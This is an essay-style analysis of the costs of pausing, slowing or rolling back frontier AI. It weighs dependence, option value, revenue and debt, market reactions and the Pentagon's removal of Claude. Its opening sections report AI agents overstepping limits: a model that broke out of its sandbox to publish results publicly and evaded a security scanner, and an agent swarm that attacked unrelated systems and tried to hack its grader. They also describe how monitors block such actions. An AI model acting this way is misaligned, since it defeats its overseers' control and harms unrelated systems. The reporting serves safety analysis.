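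Some faults in AI agents are so rare that they are very hard to find without a lot of use. Anthropic has a monitor that checks what AI agents on its own systems are about to do and blocks dangerous actions. According to IT之家, it blocked about 0.002 percent of more than a billion agent decisions in August 2026. At that rate, a test of 1,000 decisions would have about a 2 percent chance of including even one blocked action, while a billion decisions would include about 20,000. Some of the blocks may have been false alarms.

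OpenAI has described a case from 2026 in which it gave staff limited, monitored access to a model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model did things that OpenAI's tests had not caught. It was told to post some results only to an internal channel, but it spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and published the results on a public site. In another task, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions and deliberately evaded a security scanner that had stopped its first attempt.

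OpenAI paused access. It turned the incidents into new tests and trained the model to retain its instructions better over long sessions. Because each step could look acceptable by itself, OpenAI also built a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can stop a session and alert the user. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behavior, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access, and by July 20 it had seen no serious evasion in several weeks.

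This is good evidence that use can expose a fault in time to fix it. It is weaker evidence for the value of economic dependence, because the users were OpenAI's own staff. Millions of customers would use a model in more varied situations and so expose more faults, but they would also make it harder to switch off. OpenAI lists the ability to pause or roll back among the requirements for iterative deployment. Pausing was easy here because no hospital or bank was relying on the model. Learning from use therefore works best before customers come to depend on the model, even though their dependence is supposed to fund it.

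A second case helped change Amodei's mind but did not lead to a completed fix. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading their work. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but the incident was one of Amodei's two main reasons for calling for a slowdown. The incident looks like the medium-sized warning that Christiano feared might never come. Similar but less severe incidents have occurred at other companies, including Anthropic.

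People still have to review the evidence that use produces. Anthropic's other monitoring system, which reviews completed work, flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and about 50 of them reach a human reviewer. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected that the company's account of iterative deployment favors releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. A company following that rule would learn a great deal from recoverable mistakes, but it would also discover an unrecoverable mistake after making it.

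### Why slow down now and not in 2023

Amodei's essay also contains the clearest argument that safety researchers need capable models to study. He thinks slowing AI made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have said what to do with the extra time. The models of that period could not act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception, cheating or cyberattacks. Studying them to solve alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do show such behavior, so researchers can examine it directly. He believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

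OpenAI's long-running model is evidence for the factual part of this view. Earlier models stopped trying when they reached the sandbox's limits, so nobody could have used them to study a model that kept trying to escape.

The conclusion about 2023 is less secure, partly because alignment research is only one use of the extra time. Amodei himself says a slowdown would give the public more time to deliberate about AI, and people could have used that time in 2023. Governments could also have worked on the chip monitoring and inspections that Barnett's plan requires, which can be practiced without an advanced model.

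The cost of stopping matters too. In the earlier invented example, a halt costs 7.5 times as much in year 4 as in year 0, so a year of delay would have to be 7.5 times as useful by then to be better value. If the comparison with bacteria is even roughly right, the usefulness of a year of delay grows by much more than that for alignment research, but probably not for lawmaking. The same issue arises in Gan's model, where it is better to spend compute on safety early and on serving customers later, because early knowledge reduces all the danger that follows. The exception is when safety research quickly becomes more productive, and Amodei is in effect saying that it has.

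His argument could also be used to postpone a slowdown indefinitely, because next year's models will always be better research subjects than this year's. Amodei avoids this problem by arguing that circumstances have changed, since AI now speeds up its own development and a more capable swarm with the same faults could do catastrophic damage. Still, the argument depends on developers recognizing when models are realistic enough to learn from but not yet too dangerous to build. It also depends on having capable models rather than millions of customers, although customers' money helps pay for the models.

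Amodei accepts that the time gained is worth little unless people use it well, and others want to require that they do. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) describes a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for companies to adopt common limits on their models and cross each one only once they can understand and monitor AI behavior to an agreed standard. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose moving compute from capability research to customers and safety research. They estimate that capping capability research at 15 percent of compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They expect this to be too short to prevent an AI takeover and want governments to use the year to set up more lasting controls.

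Under both proposals, existing customers would keep their AI, and under the second they would also get more compute. A slowdown would therefore preserve the money and research subjects on which this view rests. Anthropic expects its compute figures to shift if companies coordinate on a slowdown. If the safety share stayed near 6 percent, that would suggest the companies were wasting the time it gave them.

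## The view that a rising cost of stopping reflects real value

Some people accept that society will lose more by halting AI as time passes, but they don't see this as a trap. If AI cures diseases and raises incomes, the loss grows each year because people would have more benefits to give up. On this view, people who become reluctant to stop are judging the situation correctly.

*AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, a forum essay by Matthew Barnett (not the MIRI researcher who listed the fifteen pathways), makes this claim directly. Pause advocates often say they favor technology and growth, with AI as the single exception. Barnett argues that this will sound less credible as AI accounts for more of the growth. Simple growth models predict that AI able to replace human labor would make the economy grow about ten times as fast or more, so stopping AI would stop nearly all improvement in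 living standards. Barnett compares pausing AI today to pausing electricity in 1880, a single exception that would have threatened progress on most other technologies.

Pausing AI progress costs more income when AI contributes more to growth. If an economy grows by 2 percent a year and AI contributes half a percentage point, a year without AI progress costs 0.5 percent of income. If the economy grows by 20 percent and AI contributes 18 points, the same pause costs 18 percent.

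But the electricity comparison is about the growth people would forgo, not dependence. Hardly anyone used electric power in 1880, so a pause then would have disrupted very little. By 1931, when US officials considered cutting the power for two minutes, doing so would have caused immediate disruption. Barnett's argument would therefore count against a frontier pause even if nobody relied on AI yet.

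Growth might also continue under a frontier pause. One reader of the essay replied that even if AI stopped improving at 2027 levels, growth would still rise comfortably above 5 percent a year as people adapted AI to robotics and other uses. Barnett answered that most pause proposals would limit the supply of AI chips, which robotics also needs. Neither had much evidence about how much growth today's models could still produce.

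The larger difference is that nobody in 1880 had a serious reason to think electricity might kill everyone. Barnett replies that farming destroyed the world of many hunter-gatherers, but the wider world went on. He adds that a future full of digital minds could be valuable even without humans, though he expects humans and digital minds to coexist peacefully. Few people who fear extinction will find this reassuring. But the economic claim doesn't depend on his reply, since growth can be very valuable even if extinction would be far worse than losing that growth.

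### When reluctance to stop is a poor guide

A company's reluctance to stop reflects what it would lose by stopping. This matches society's loss only if the company also bears the harm its AI may do. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, give the example of AI-made disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms.

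Companies may also keep going because a company that stopped alone would lose profit to its rivals. Suppose two rivals would each lose 10 units of profit by pausing together but gain 15 from the reduced danger. If only one paused, it would lose 30 units to the other, and most of the danger would remain. Both therefore keep going, although each would be 5 units better off if both paused.

People who use AI may undervalue the skills they lose by using it. *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) models a population whose ability to handle unfamiliar problems declines as AI does more of the work. Society values that ability more than each user does, partly because it supports public reasoning, so people use more AI than is best for society. Moderate use can still benefit everyone. People would fall back on these same skills after a rollback, so if this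 model is right, users will tend to let the alternatives to AI decay too far.

### What waiting is worth

Irreversible harm gives society another reason to hold back, even when adopting AI looks like a good bet. Businesses already apply this reasoning to their own money. A firm can't recover what it spends on installing AI, so it should generally want more than a small expected profit before committing. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) describes a pilot project as a way for the firm to learn first at a limited cost.

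Suppose society can use an AI system for two periods, and it brings 10 units of benefit in each. There is a 20 percent chance that it also does 40 units of damage per period. The expected damage is 8 per period, so the expected gain is 2 and adoption looks worthwhile.

If society can't undo adoption, adopting now is worth 2 in each period, or 4 in total. If it waits one period and learns in the meantime whether the system is safe, it gets nothing in the first period. In the second, it adopts the system only if it is safe, and an 80 percent chance of 10 is worth 8. Waiting is therefore worth twice as much as adopting now, even though adopting now has a positive expected value. The extra 4 units are the option value of waiting.

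The result changes if society can undo adoption, or if it can discover the harm only by using the system:

| How society discovers the harm | Can it undo adoption? | Value of adopting now | Value of waiting one period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time alone reveals it | Yes | 10 | 8 |
| Time alone reveals it | No | 4 | 8 |
| Only use reveals it | Yes | 10 | 2 |
| Only use reveals it | No | 4 | 2 |

Waiting is better than adopting now only when time alone reveals the harm and society can't undo adoption. In the table, dependence that removes the ability to go back lowers the value of adopting now from 10 to 4, even though the system is just as useful and just as dangerous.

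### Why faster growth can call for slower adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman study the case in which time alone reveals the harm. In their model, each sector of the economy uses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may have disastrous uses. If it does, they become apparent at a random time, and some of the sectors that adopted it can't switch back. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely, so it is best to adopt slowly at first and speed up as confidence grows.

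In their numerical example, the old technology improves by 2 percent a year, and the chance that a disaster will ever come starts at 20 percent. If one is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average. It does damage worth one to five times a sector's output, and half of the sectors using the new technology cannot stop using it. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8 percent.

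In the model, a better technology should spread more slowly, mainly because damage is proportional to the technology's abilities. In a sector that can't switch back, losses therefore grow as fast as the technology does. At the example's discount rate of 4 percent a year, a loss that starts at 1 unit a year and grows by 2.6 percent annually has a present value of about 71 units. If it grows by 3.8 percent, the present value is 500 units. Faster growth also puts more of the benefit in the distant future, so a short delay at the start gives up a smaller share of it.

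The result depends on the damage being large. When the damage in a sector is smaller than what the new technology produces there, faster growth means adoption should be faster. The model also can't handle the growth that Matthew Barnett has in mind, because it requires growth below the discount rate. Otherwise the total value of the future is infinite.

The model's most important assumption for a pause is that the new technology improves at the same rate whether or not anyone adopts it, so slow adoption does not delay progress. The model therefore supports deploying AI slowly while development continues, which would limit dependence but would not be a frontier pause. In practice, companies pay for development partly with revenue from customers, so slow adoption would probably slow development as well.

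The model also supports the point about private reluctance. Firms that count only part of the damage adopt AI too fast, and the sectors where it does the most social harm may adopt it first. A tax on AI use at the same rate in every sector can slow adoption but can't change which sectors adopt first. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest keeping AI out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk looks low enough.

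### If only use reveals the harm

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Joshua Gans (2024) changes one assumption and gets a different answer. In his two-period model, the chance of discovering a harm equals the share of the economy that has adopted AI, so society learns nothing by waiting, as in the last two rows of the table.

If society can undo adoption, it should adopt fully at once or not at all. Full adoption can make sense even when it has an expected loss at first. If the chance of harm in the example rises to 30 percent, adoption has an expected loss of 2 in the first period. By the second period, society knows whether the system is safe and can undo adoption if it isn't, so the 70 percent chance of gaining 10 is worth 7. The expected gain over both periods is 5.

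If society can't undo adoption, a partial rollout can be best. With the original 20 percent chance of harm, adopting in two thirds of the economy is worth about 4.7, compared with 4 for full adoption and 2 for waiting. Society gets less benefit and less information than from full adoption, but it is left with less damage if the system is harmful. Gans finds that even a somewhat pessimistic planner may want a limited rollout to learn.

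Gans's assumption is plausible for many ordinary harms. A laboratory can test whether a chatbot gives wrong answers, but not how schools will change once every student has one. The assumption is poor for a catastrophe, because society must survive the first period to use what it learned. Gans is mostly concerned with lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks, and says little about extinction. Society may also not need much adoption to learn. OpenAI found serious faults in its long-running model when only its own staff were using it.

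His policy advice is more cautious than one might expect from the model. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans recommends small experiments while people can still limit the damage, instead of a pause. The earlier paper also argues for public funding of alternative AI designs, because harms may emerge only after the dominant design has advanced too far for anyone to switch. This advice is close to Collingridge's.

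In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) allow for both kinds of learning. They assume that society can't reverse the technology and that its developer may ignore some of the harm or collect an unusually large share of the gains. Under these assumptions, a regulator who doesn't know what the developer has learned gets the best worst-case outcome by capping how much the technology can grow in each period and revising the cap as evidence arrives. The cap can fall to zero, which would halt growth.

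### Growth against extinction

Charles Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) weighs a richer world against the chance that everyone dies, which none of these models does. His first model assumes that AI raises growth to 10 percent a year and carries a 1 percent chance of extinction for each year of use. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, or roughly six times what the average person consumes in a year. A 1 percent chance of losing a year of life is therefore equivalent to losing 6 percent of a year's consumption, which is less than the 10 percent gain, so society should continue using AI. If the risk is 2 percent, the loss is 12 percent and society should stop immediately. Jones describes these risk figures as "completely made up".

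At a 1 percent annual risk of extinction, how long society should run AI depends on how quickly extra income loses its value. If every doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being, society should run AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one in three chance of extinction. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, society should stop after about four and a half years, with consumption up by 57 percent and a 4 percent chance of extinction.

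As AI makes people richer in this model, extra money matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they eventually want to stop developing it. The electricity comparison suggests the opposite. The model's result depends partly on people keeping everything AI has already given them, which would be roughly true under a frontier pause but not under a rollback. The model also implies that poor people should be more willing than rich people to gamble on AI, which would make it harder for countries to agree on a pause.

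Jones's second model treats extinction as a single risk that society takes when it adopts AI. It also allows AI to cut the death rate in half, which would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table gives the highest chance of extinction that would be worth accepting:

| Well-being from each doubling of income, compared with the doubling before | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings infinite income at once | AI brings 10% growth and halves the death rate |
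|---|---|---|---|
| Almost the same | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| Half as much | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| A quarter as much | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Unless extra income keeps nearly all its value as people get richer, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk of death. Longer lives justify a much larger risk, because people are then trading one risk of death against another. So the best argument that a halt would sacrifice something of great value is about medicine rather than growth. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Matthew Barnett (2026) also gives faster medical progress for people alive today as one of his main reasons for speeding up AI.

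Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes this reasoning further by considering only the interests of people who already exist. Since they will all die eventually without better medicine, the paper compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition and finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls this kind of case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. In Bostrom's models, however, the best plan is often to reach human-level general AI quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026).

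Jones's second model compares only adopting AI with never adopting it, whereas a pause would postpone the benefits. He notes that it may be best to delay until safety work has reduced the risk as far as it can. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models such a delay. In its central scenario, a company puts all its computing power into safety research for seven and a half months and then resumes development. Customers lose about 4 percent of the value of five years of service, and the company keeps the monthly risk of catastrophe below a fixed limit. But nobody has measured how productive safety research is, and if it is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can meet that limit without delaying development by more than a year.

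### Benefits or lost alternatives

This view disagrees with the first partly about how much of the cost of stopping is lost benefit and how much is decay of the alternatives. The hospital in the MIRI essay saved 100 lives a week before it used AI and saves 200 with it. Suppose its staff have since lost their old skills and could save only 60 without AI. Removing the AI would then mean 140 fewer lives saved each week, 40 of them because of the lost skills.

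A government deciding whether to remove the AI has to count all 140 deaths, because those patients would die whatever the reason. But regular practice without AI might have prevented the extra 40 deaths while keeping nearly all of AI's benefit, so people who think that benefit is enormous have as much reason as anyone to want that practice.

Even if the cost of a halt consisted entirely of lost real benefits, a halt would still become harder to justify as AI improved. Matthew Barnett and the writers who fear that the chance to pause is disappearing can agree on that prediction. They disagree about whether refusing to halt would be a mistake, and the answer depends mostly on how dangerous the next models are.

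In a frontier pause, the hospital would lose only the additional lives that a better model might save, perhaps 50 a week. The electricity comparison describes this kind of loss.

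## What a pause would have to stop, and who would pay

The measures a government could use to restrain AI would take very different things away from people. The table lists five, roughly from the smallest loss to the largest.

| Measure | What stops | What continues | Who loses first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit on capability gains | The fastest improvement | Slower training; all current use | Leading developers and their investors |
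| Halt to large training runs | Work on more capable models | All current use; small or narrow training runs | Leading developers, chipmakers, people the next model would have helped |
| Freeze on new deployments | New releases and new uses | Current use; training, unless a separate rule halts it | Firms that have not adopted AI yet; developers who need new customers |
| Withdrawal of one model | Use of that model | Use of every other model | Its customers and its developer |
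| General shutdown | Use of all advanced AI | Work that people can still do without it | Everyone who relies on AI, directly or through someone else |

The order is approximate. Withdrawing a little-used model would cost less than a year without large training runs, and a strict speed limit could cost almost as much as a halt.

Amodei asked for a slowdown in his September 2026 essay. Customers would keep what they have and wait longer for something better, and he expected progress would "still seem fast". Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for legislation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the general pacing of frontier models separately from a speed limit meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. A speed limit would disrupt customers little but would not be easy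 to enforce. Barnett, the MIRI researcher, points out that slowing AI takes largely the same monitoring as halting it, because someone still has to check how the chips are being used.

Under the training halt Barnett describes, a company could still train a small model for a narrow, safe purpose, but developers would lose their main way of staying ahead of competitors. Barnett thinks governments would also have to restrict some research if the halt lasted more than a few months, so some scientists would have to stop their work.

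A freeze on new deployments would bar developers from releasing new models and customers from putting existing ones to new uses. A clinic that already schedules patients with AI could continue, but other clinics could not start. The freeze would keep dependence from growing, which a training halt alone would not do, since firms could keep adopting today's models. But developers could still train stronger models and use them internally, so a freeze would address dangers from wide use better than dangers from the most capable models.

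Withdrawing one model takes AI away from people who already use it. If a rival's model is almost as good, those users mainly pay for switching and testing, and the rival gains the business. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). That order covered one supplier and one group of customers, who could still buy from other companies. Switching would not help if every leading model had the same fault.

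A general shutdown would take away the substitutes too, and people would have to rely on whatever skills and equipment they had kept. Many firms would also lose service on the same day because they share suppliers. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warns that AI is deepening connections across the financial system through common technologies and providers. A bank that doesn't use AI itself could still be in trouble if the company processing its payments depends on it.

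### Halting training without halting use

The main objection to the entrenchment argument is that it doesn't distinguish between these measures. People depend on the AI they already have, and a frontier pause would leave it running. If a hospital's staff have forgotten how to schedule patients by hand, that is a strong reason to keep the scheduling system running, but it has little bearing on whether to train a more capable model. In the earlier invented example, the cost of halting rose from 2 units to 90 over eight years. If most of that increase came from reliance on deployed systems, it would be a cost of a rollback, and a frontier pause might still be fairly cheap in year 8.

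Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, slightly above the preliminary figure, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Revenue grew 47 percent from the previous quarter, compared with about 144 percent in the second quarter.

Suppose that each measure begins right after that quarter, lasts a year, and applies to every frontier developer, so that Anthropic loses no customers to a company that kept going. A rollback of all AI then costs Anthropic everything it would have earned that year. A frontier pause costs it only the growth that new models would have brought. Nobody knows what share of growth that is, so the table shows one case in which the quarterly growth rate halves and another in which growth stops.

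| Quarterly growth with no pause or rollback | Revenue lost in a rollback | Lost in a frontier pause if the growth rate halves | Lost in a frontier pause if growth stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $87 billion | $10 billion | $19 billion |
| 20% | $110 billion | $23 billion | $42 billion |
| 47% | $195 billion | $77 billion | $127 billion |

With growth of 20 percent a quarter, a frontier pause would cost between a fifth and two fifths as much revenue as a rollback, which supports the objection. But at 47 percent, a pause that stopped all growth would cost about two thirds as much as a rollback, because most of the year's revenue would have come from growth. It would also cost more than Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rate of $68 billion a year. This is Matthew Barnett's point about fast growth, applied to one company. The bottom row is probably too high, since Parekh (2026) reports in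 *AI* that Anthropic itself expects growth to slow, possibly significantly.

Revenue also understates how much worse a rollback would be for customers than a frontier pause. Customers buy AI because it is worth more to them than it costs, so their loss in a rollback would exceed Anthropic's lost sales, and they would also have to pay for replacements. In a frontier pause, competitors could catch up and prices could fall further, so some of Anthropic's lost revenue would be savings for its customers. Price cuts on new models and contract discounts already took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters.

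### When a training halt is not enough

The objection holds only if the models already in use are safe enough to keep. If a deployed model could already cause a catastrophe, canceling its successor would leave the danger in place.

Some models that would be harmless in a hospital could be dangerous in an AI laboratory because they can do AI research. Anthropic told investors that its models write a large and growing share of its code and "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research". A developer could use such a model during a training halt to look for better algorithms. It could then train a much stronger model with the same chips once the halt ended, or sooner if enforcement was weak.

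Governments could respond without switching everything off. Barnett describes two ways to control how dangerous models are run. Inspectors could look for forbidden work, such as AI research or the development of biological weapons, or verify that chips run only approved models. If the danger came only from AI research, governments could stop that use alone. Most customers could carry on much as before, although someone would be checking what they ran, and AI companies would bear most of the economic loss. This would not work if ordinary customers could cause the catastrophe themselves, or if the model had leaked and people were running it on unmonitored hardware.

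Countries that can't verify a training halt may also have to turn their chips off, the outcome Barnett warned about. A shutdown would raise the cost of a year's pause for Anthropic from at most $42 billion to $110 billion in the example with 20 percent growth. Barnett wants governments to fund better monitoring now, because existing methods have to get beyond prototypes and demonstrations and withstand attacks by states. That seems a good investment even for a government that never expects to order a pause, since it would cost little compared with an unnecessary shutdown and users would give up nothing in the meantime.

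### Money spent in expectation of better models

The objection's other weakness is that it covers only users, who depend on existing models. Many investors have paid for models that don't exist yet. Barnett mentions that companies are building data centers on the assumption that capabilities will keep improving. A frontier pause would contradict that assumption even if every customer's service continued unchanged.

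Anthropic's commitments are an unusually well documented example. By November 2026 the company had agreed to $900.9 billion in purchases and leases, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). About $70.7 billion of this is due in the year after September 30, 2026, and the company expects to incur $451.6 billion in total before the end of 2030. That leaves about $381 billion for the 39 months starting in October 2027, or roughly $117 billion a year. Revenue at its third-quarter level would cover $68 billion a year.

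Some of the contracts may require payment even if Anthropic does not use the capacity, so leaving its training chips idle might not save much money. The company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and it was preparing to sell shares. It could therefore get through a year of flat revenue, but several years would be much harder because it also has to pay salaries and other costs.

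These figures make a pause look somewhat harder than it would be. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion of that total came with conditions or termination rights. Amodei has said that the company plans around a growth scenario near the 10th percentile, which about nine in ten outcomes would beat, so that it can still meet its obligations if demand is weaker than expected. Its revenue could also keep growing during a frontier pause as more firms adopted existing models. If it grew 10 percent a quarter, it would pass $117 billion a year after six quarters.

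If Anthropic had to cut its contracts, the losses would spread to other companies. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell it computing power, own stakes in it, compete with it and buy its products (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). They would lose a large customer, and their stakes in Anthropic would be worth less.

Much of the money for AI is borrowed, so people outside the industry have a stake in continued progress. In its November 2026 report, the Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". It estimated that the largest cloud companies would issue more than $305 billion in AI-related bonds in 2026, more than twice as much as in 2025. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) adds that this is about 8 percent of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. With chipmakers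 and data center operators included, the industry would borrow more than the British government.

The Bank also put the cloud companies' debts and other commitments at more than $4 trillion. According to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026), that total includes leases, purchase commitments and guarantees, so it measures what the companies might have to pay, not expected losses. The Bank warned that these commitments could come under strain if people lowered their expectations of future AI revenue. A credible frontier pause would probably lower those expectations. In a severe shock, investors who lost money on shares might also sell government bonds, which would raise borrowing costs for the governments that had ordered the pause.

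Investors' losses from a pause would differ from society's. The data centers would still exist and could run current models for more people. Society would lose whatever better models would have added, while a bondholder could lose savings and so have good reason to oppose a pause even if it benefited most people. Some borrowers could gain, since the Bank thinks AI investment may be pushing up interest rates for governments, households and other businesses. But the same investment has supported global growth, and a sharp fall in data center construction would remove some of that support.

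This kind of entrenchment can also build up before any customer becomes dependent. A company can sign a twenty-year lease for a data center that no hospital or bank has used yet. Shorter leases and termination rights would help here, though preserving manual skills would not. Collingridge gave similar advice when he recommended preferring low fixed costs.

### What investors did on September 14, 2026

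On Monday, September 14, 2026, investors had a chance to react to the idea of a slowdown. Amodei had published his essay on Saturday, and OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman and other AI leaders had quickly backed him.

The chipmakers Intel, AMD and Marvell were down 5 to 6 percent that morning, and an index of semiconductor companies was down almost 6 percent, according to Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here*. But three companies that spend heavily on AI were up: Alphabet by almost 2 percent, Microsoft by 1.6 percent and Meta by about 1.4 percent. Amazon was down about 1.6 percent. By the close, Nvidia had lost 3.4 percent and the Nasdaq 0.6 percent, but more companies in the S&P 500 had risen than fallen, according to AP's *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier* (2026). Communication services, the sector that includes Alphabet and Meta, gained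 2.79 percent over the day, while technology lost 1.67 percent, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026).

Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that a slowdown would hurt companies that sell AI infrastructure much more than the cloud companies that buy it. The buyers could stop building and keep earning money from their existing data centers. Luria compared this to Amazon's decision to build fewer warehouses after the pandemic, which left it with much more cash while it kept using the warehouses it had. His argument applies the distinction between halting training and halting use to share prices. It leaves out the cloud companies' stakes in AI developers and their contracts with them, which would lose value in a longer pause.

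Other news also moved prices that day. Oil rose above $108 a barrel in the morning because of the widening conflict in the Middle East, and the yield on ten-year US government bonds briefly reached 5 percent. Inflation figures from the previous Friday had been high, and traders put the chance of an interest rate increase that Wednesday at 88 percent. AI shares had been under pressure for some time because investors worried that they were too expensive. Oil and interest rates could explain some of the overall fall, but they explain less convincingly why Nvidia fell while three of the biggest spenders on data centers rose.

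The size of the fall is much harder to interpret. Luria doubted that a slowdown was happening, since no company had announced a moratorium on training. Nvidia's 3.4 percent fall could mean that investors saw a 10 percent chance of a halt that would cut the company's value by a third, or equally that they were sure of a delay that would hardly matter. Dan Ives, another technology analyst, thought spending might not fall at all, because Meta and other developers could use the time to catch up and China was not slowing down. He was describing a slowdown by OpenAI and Anthropic alone, which would cost chipmakers little but would do much less to reduce the danger than a wider one.

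Share prices on that day therefore give some evidence about who investors expected to lose from a slowdown, but very little about how much a real frontier pause would cost. They give no useful evidence about a rollback, because nobody had proposed one. Companies on the Nasdaq lost more than $4 trillion in value in one week that November and then partly recovered, while investors kept changing their minds about how much AI would earn.

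## How hard deployed AI systems have been to remove

In a Census Bureau survey, 24.6 percent of American businesses said they had used AI in the two weeks to October 4, 2026, up from 17.3 percent in early November 2025 (Kent Applied, *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*). Among firms with at least 250 employees, the average over the last six surveys was 40.7 percent, up from about 30 percent in February (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). Later figures may be harder to compare because, following an executive order, the Bureau has asked businesses about "Super Intelligence" instead of AI since October 19.

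Other surveys give very different numbers. In a note for the Federal Reserve (2026), the economist Jeffrey Allen compared three measures from the end of 2025, which put American adoption at about 18, 41 and 78 percent. Brown (2026), in *Every AI Adoption Number Is True*, attributes the differences to what each measure counts. The lowest is the Census figure, which counts a ten-person landscaping company the same as a bank with 40,000 employees. The middle one is the share of workers who say they use generative AI in their jobs. The highest weights firms by size, so if one executive reports that a firm uses AI anywhere, its whole workforce is counted.

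None of these figures measures dependence, meaning how far a firm's work would stop or get worse without AI. Most firms that use AI still appear to depend on it only a little. The Census working paper *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) found that 57 percent of the firms using AI last winter used it in three or fewer business functions, and 66 percent used it only to help people with tasks. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. They used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten said it had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the past three years. Such firms could probably stop using AI without much trouble.

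*AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that only about 2 percent of firms in the Census data had cut jobs because of AI, a share that has hardly changed since early 2024. Firms that used AI in more functions and spent more on adapting to it were more likely to have cut jobs. These firms would also find it hardest to go back to working without AI, since some of the people who used to do the work have left.

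### The argument that adoption is slow

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI will spread through the economy over decades, however fast the models improve. Companies have to turn new models into useful products, and organizations then have to change their routines, training and rules to use them. Factories took decades to gain much from electric motors because they first had to redesign their buildings and workflows. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine. If they are right, deployed AI will become harder to remove only gradually, and people will have more time to notice problems before they depend on it.

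The share of firms using AI is growing faster than the adoption of electricity did, but more slowly than the models are improving. In the Census survey, it has risen by about 8 percentage points a year. If it kept rising at that rate, half of American businesses would be using AI by late 2029.

Anthropic's revenue grew 47 percent in the third quarter of 2026, while the share of American businesses using AI took nearly eleven months to grow by 42 percent. Some of Anthropic's growth came from abroad or from its rivals' customers, but much of it probably came from existing customers using AI more. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore seem to be right so far about how widely AI has spread, but their argument is less reassuring about how heavily some firms rely on it. Software development is the obvious example, because programmers can test AI's work quickly and few regulators restrict its use.

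### The Pentagon's removal of Claude

The best test of how much an organization depends on AI is what happens when it has to stop using it. The most closely watched case is the Pentagon's removal of Anthropic's model Claude.

Anthropic became the first AI company approved for the Pentagon's classified networks in late 2024, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* Analysts used Claude to sort and summarize intelligence, including through the Maven Smart System, a data platform run by the contractor Palantir. Claude worked more like a chatbot than an independent agent and had no connection to weapons.

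In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. President Trump responded by ordering agencies to stop using the company's technology, giving the Pentagon and others already using Claude six months to phase it out, according to Executive Gov. Within days, news organizations reported that the Pentagon had used Claude in the war with Iran despite the order (Ticong, *Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban*, 2026). In mid-March the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer said it would take more than a month just to start moving off the Anthropic products it was using (Bloomberg, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026).

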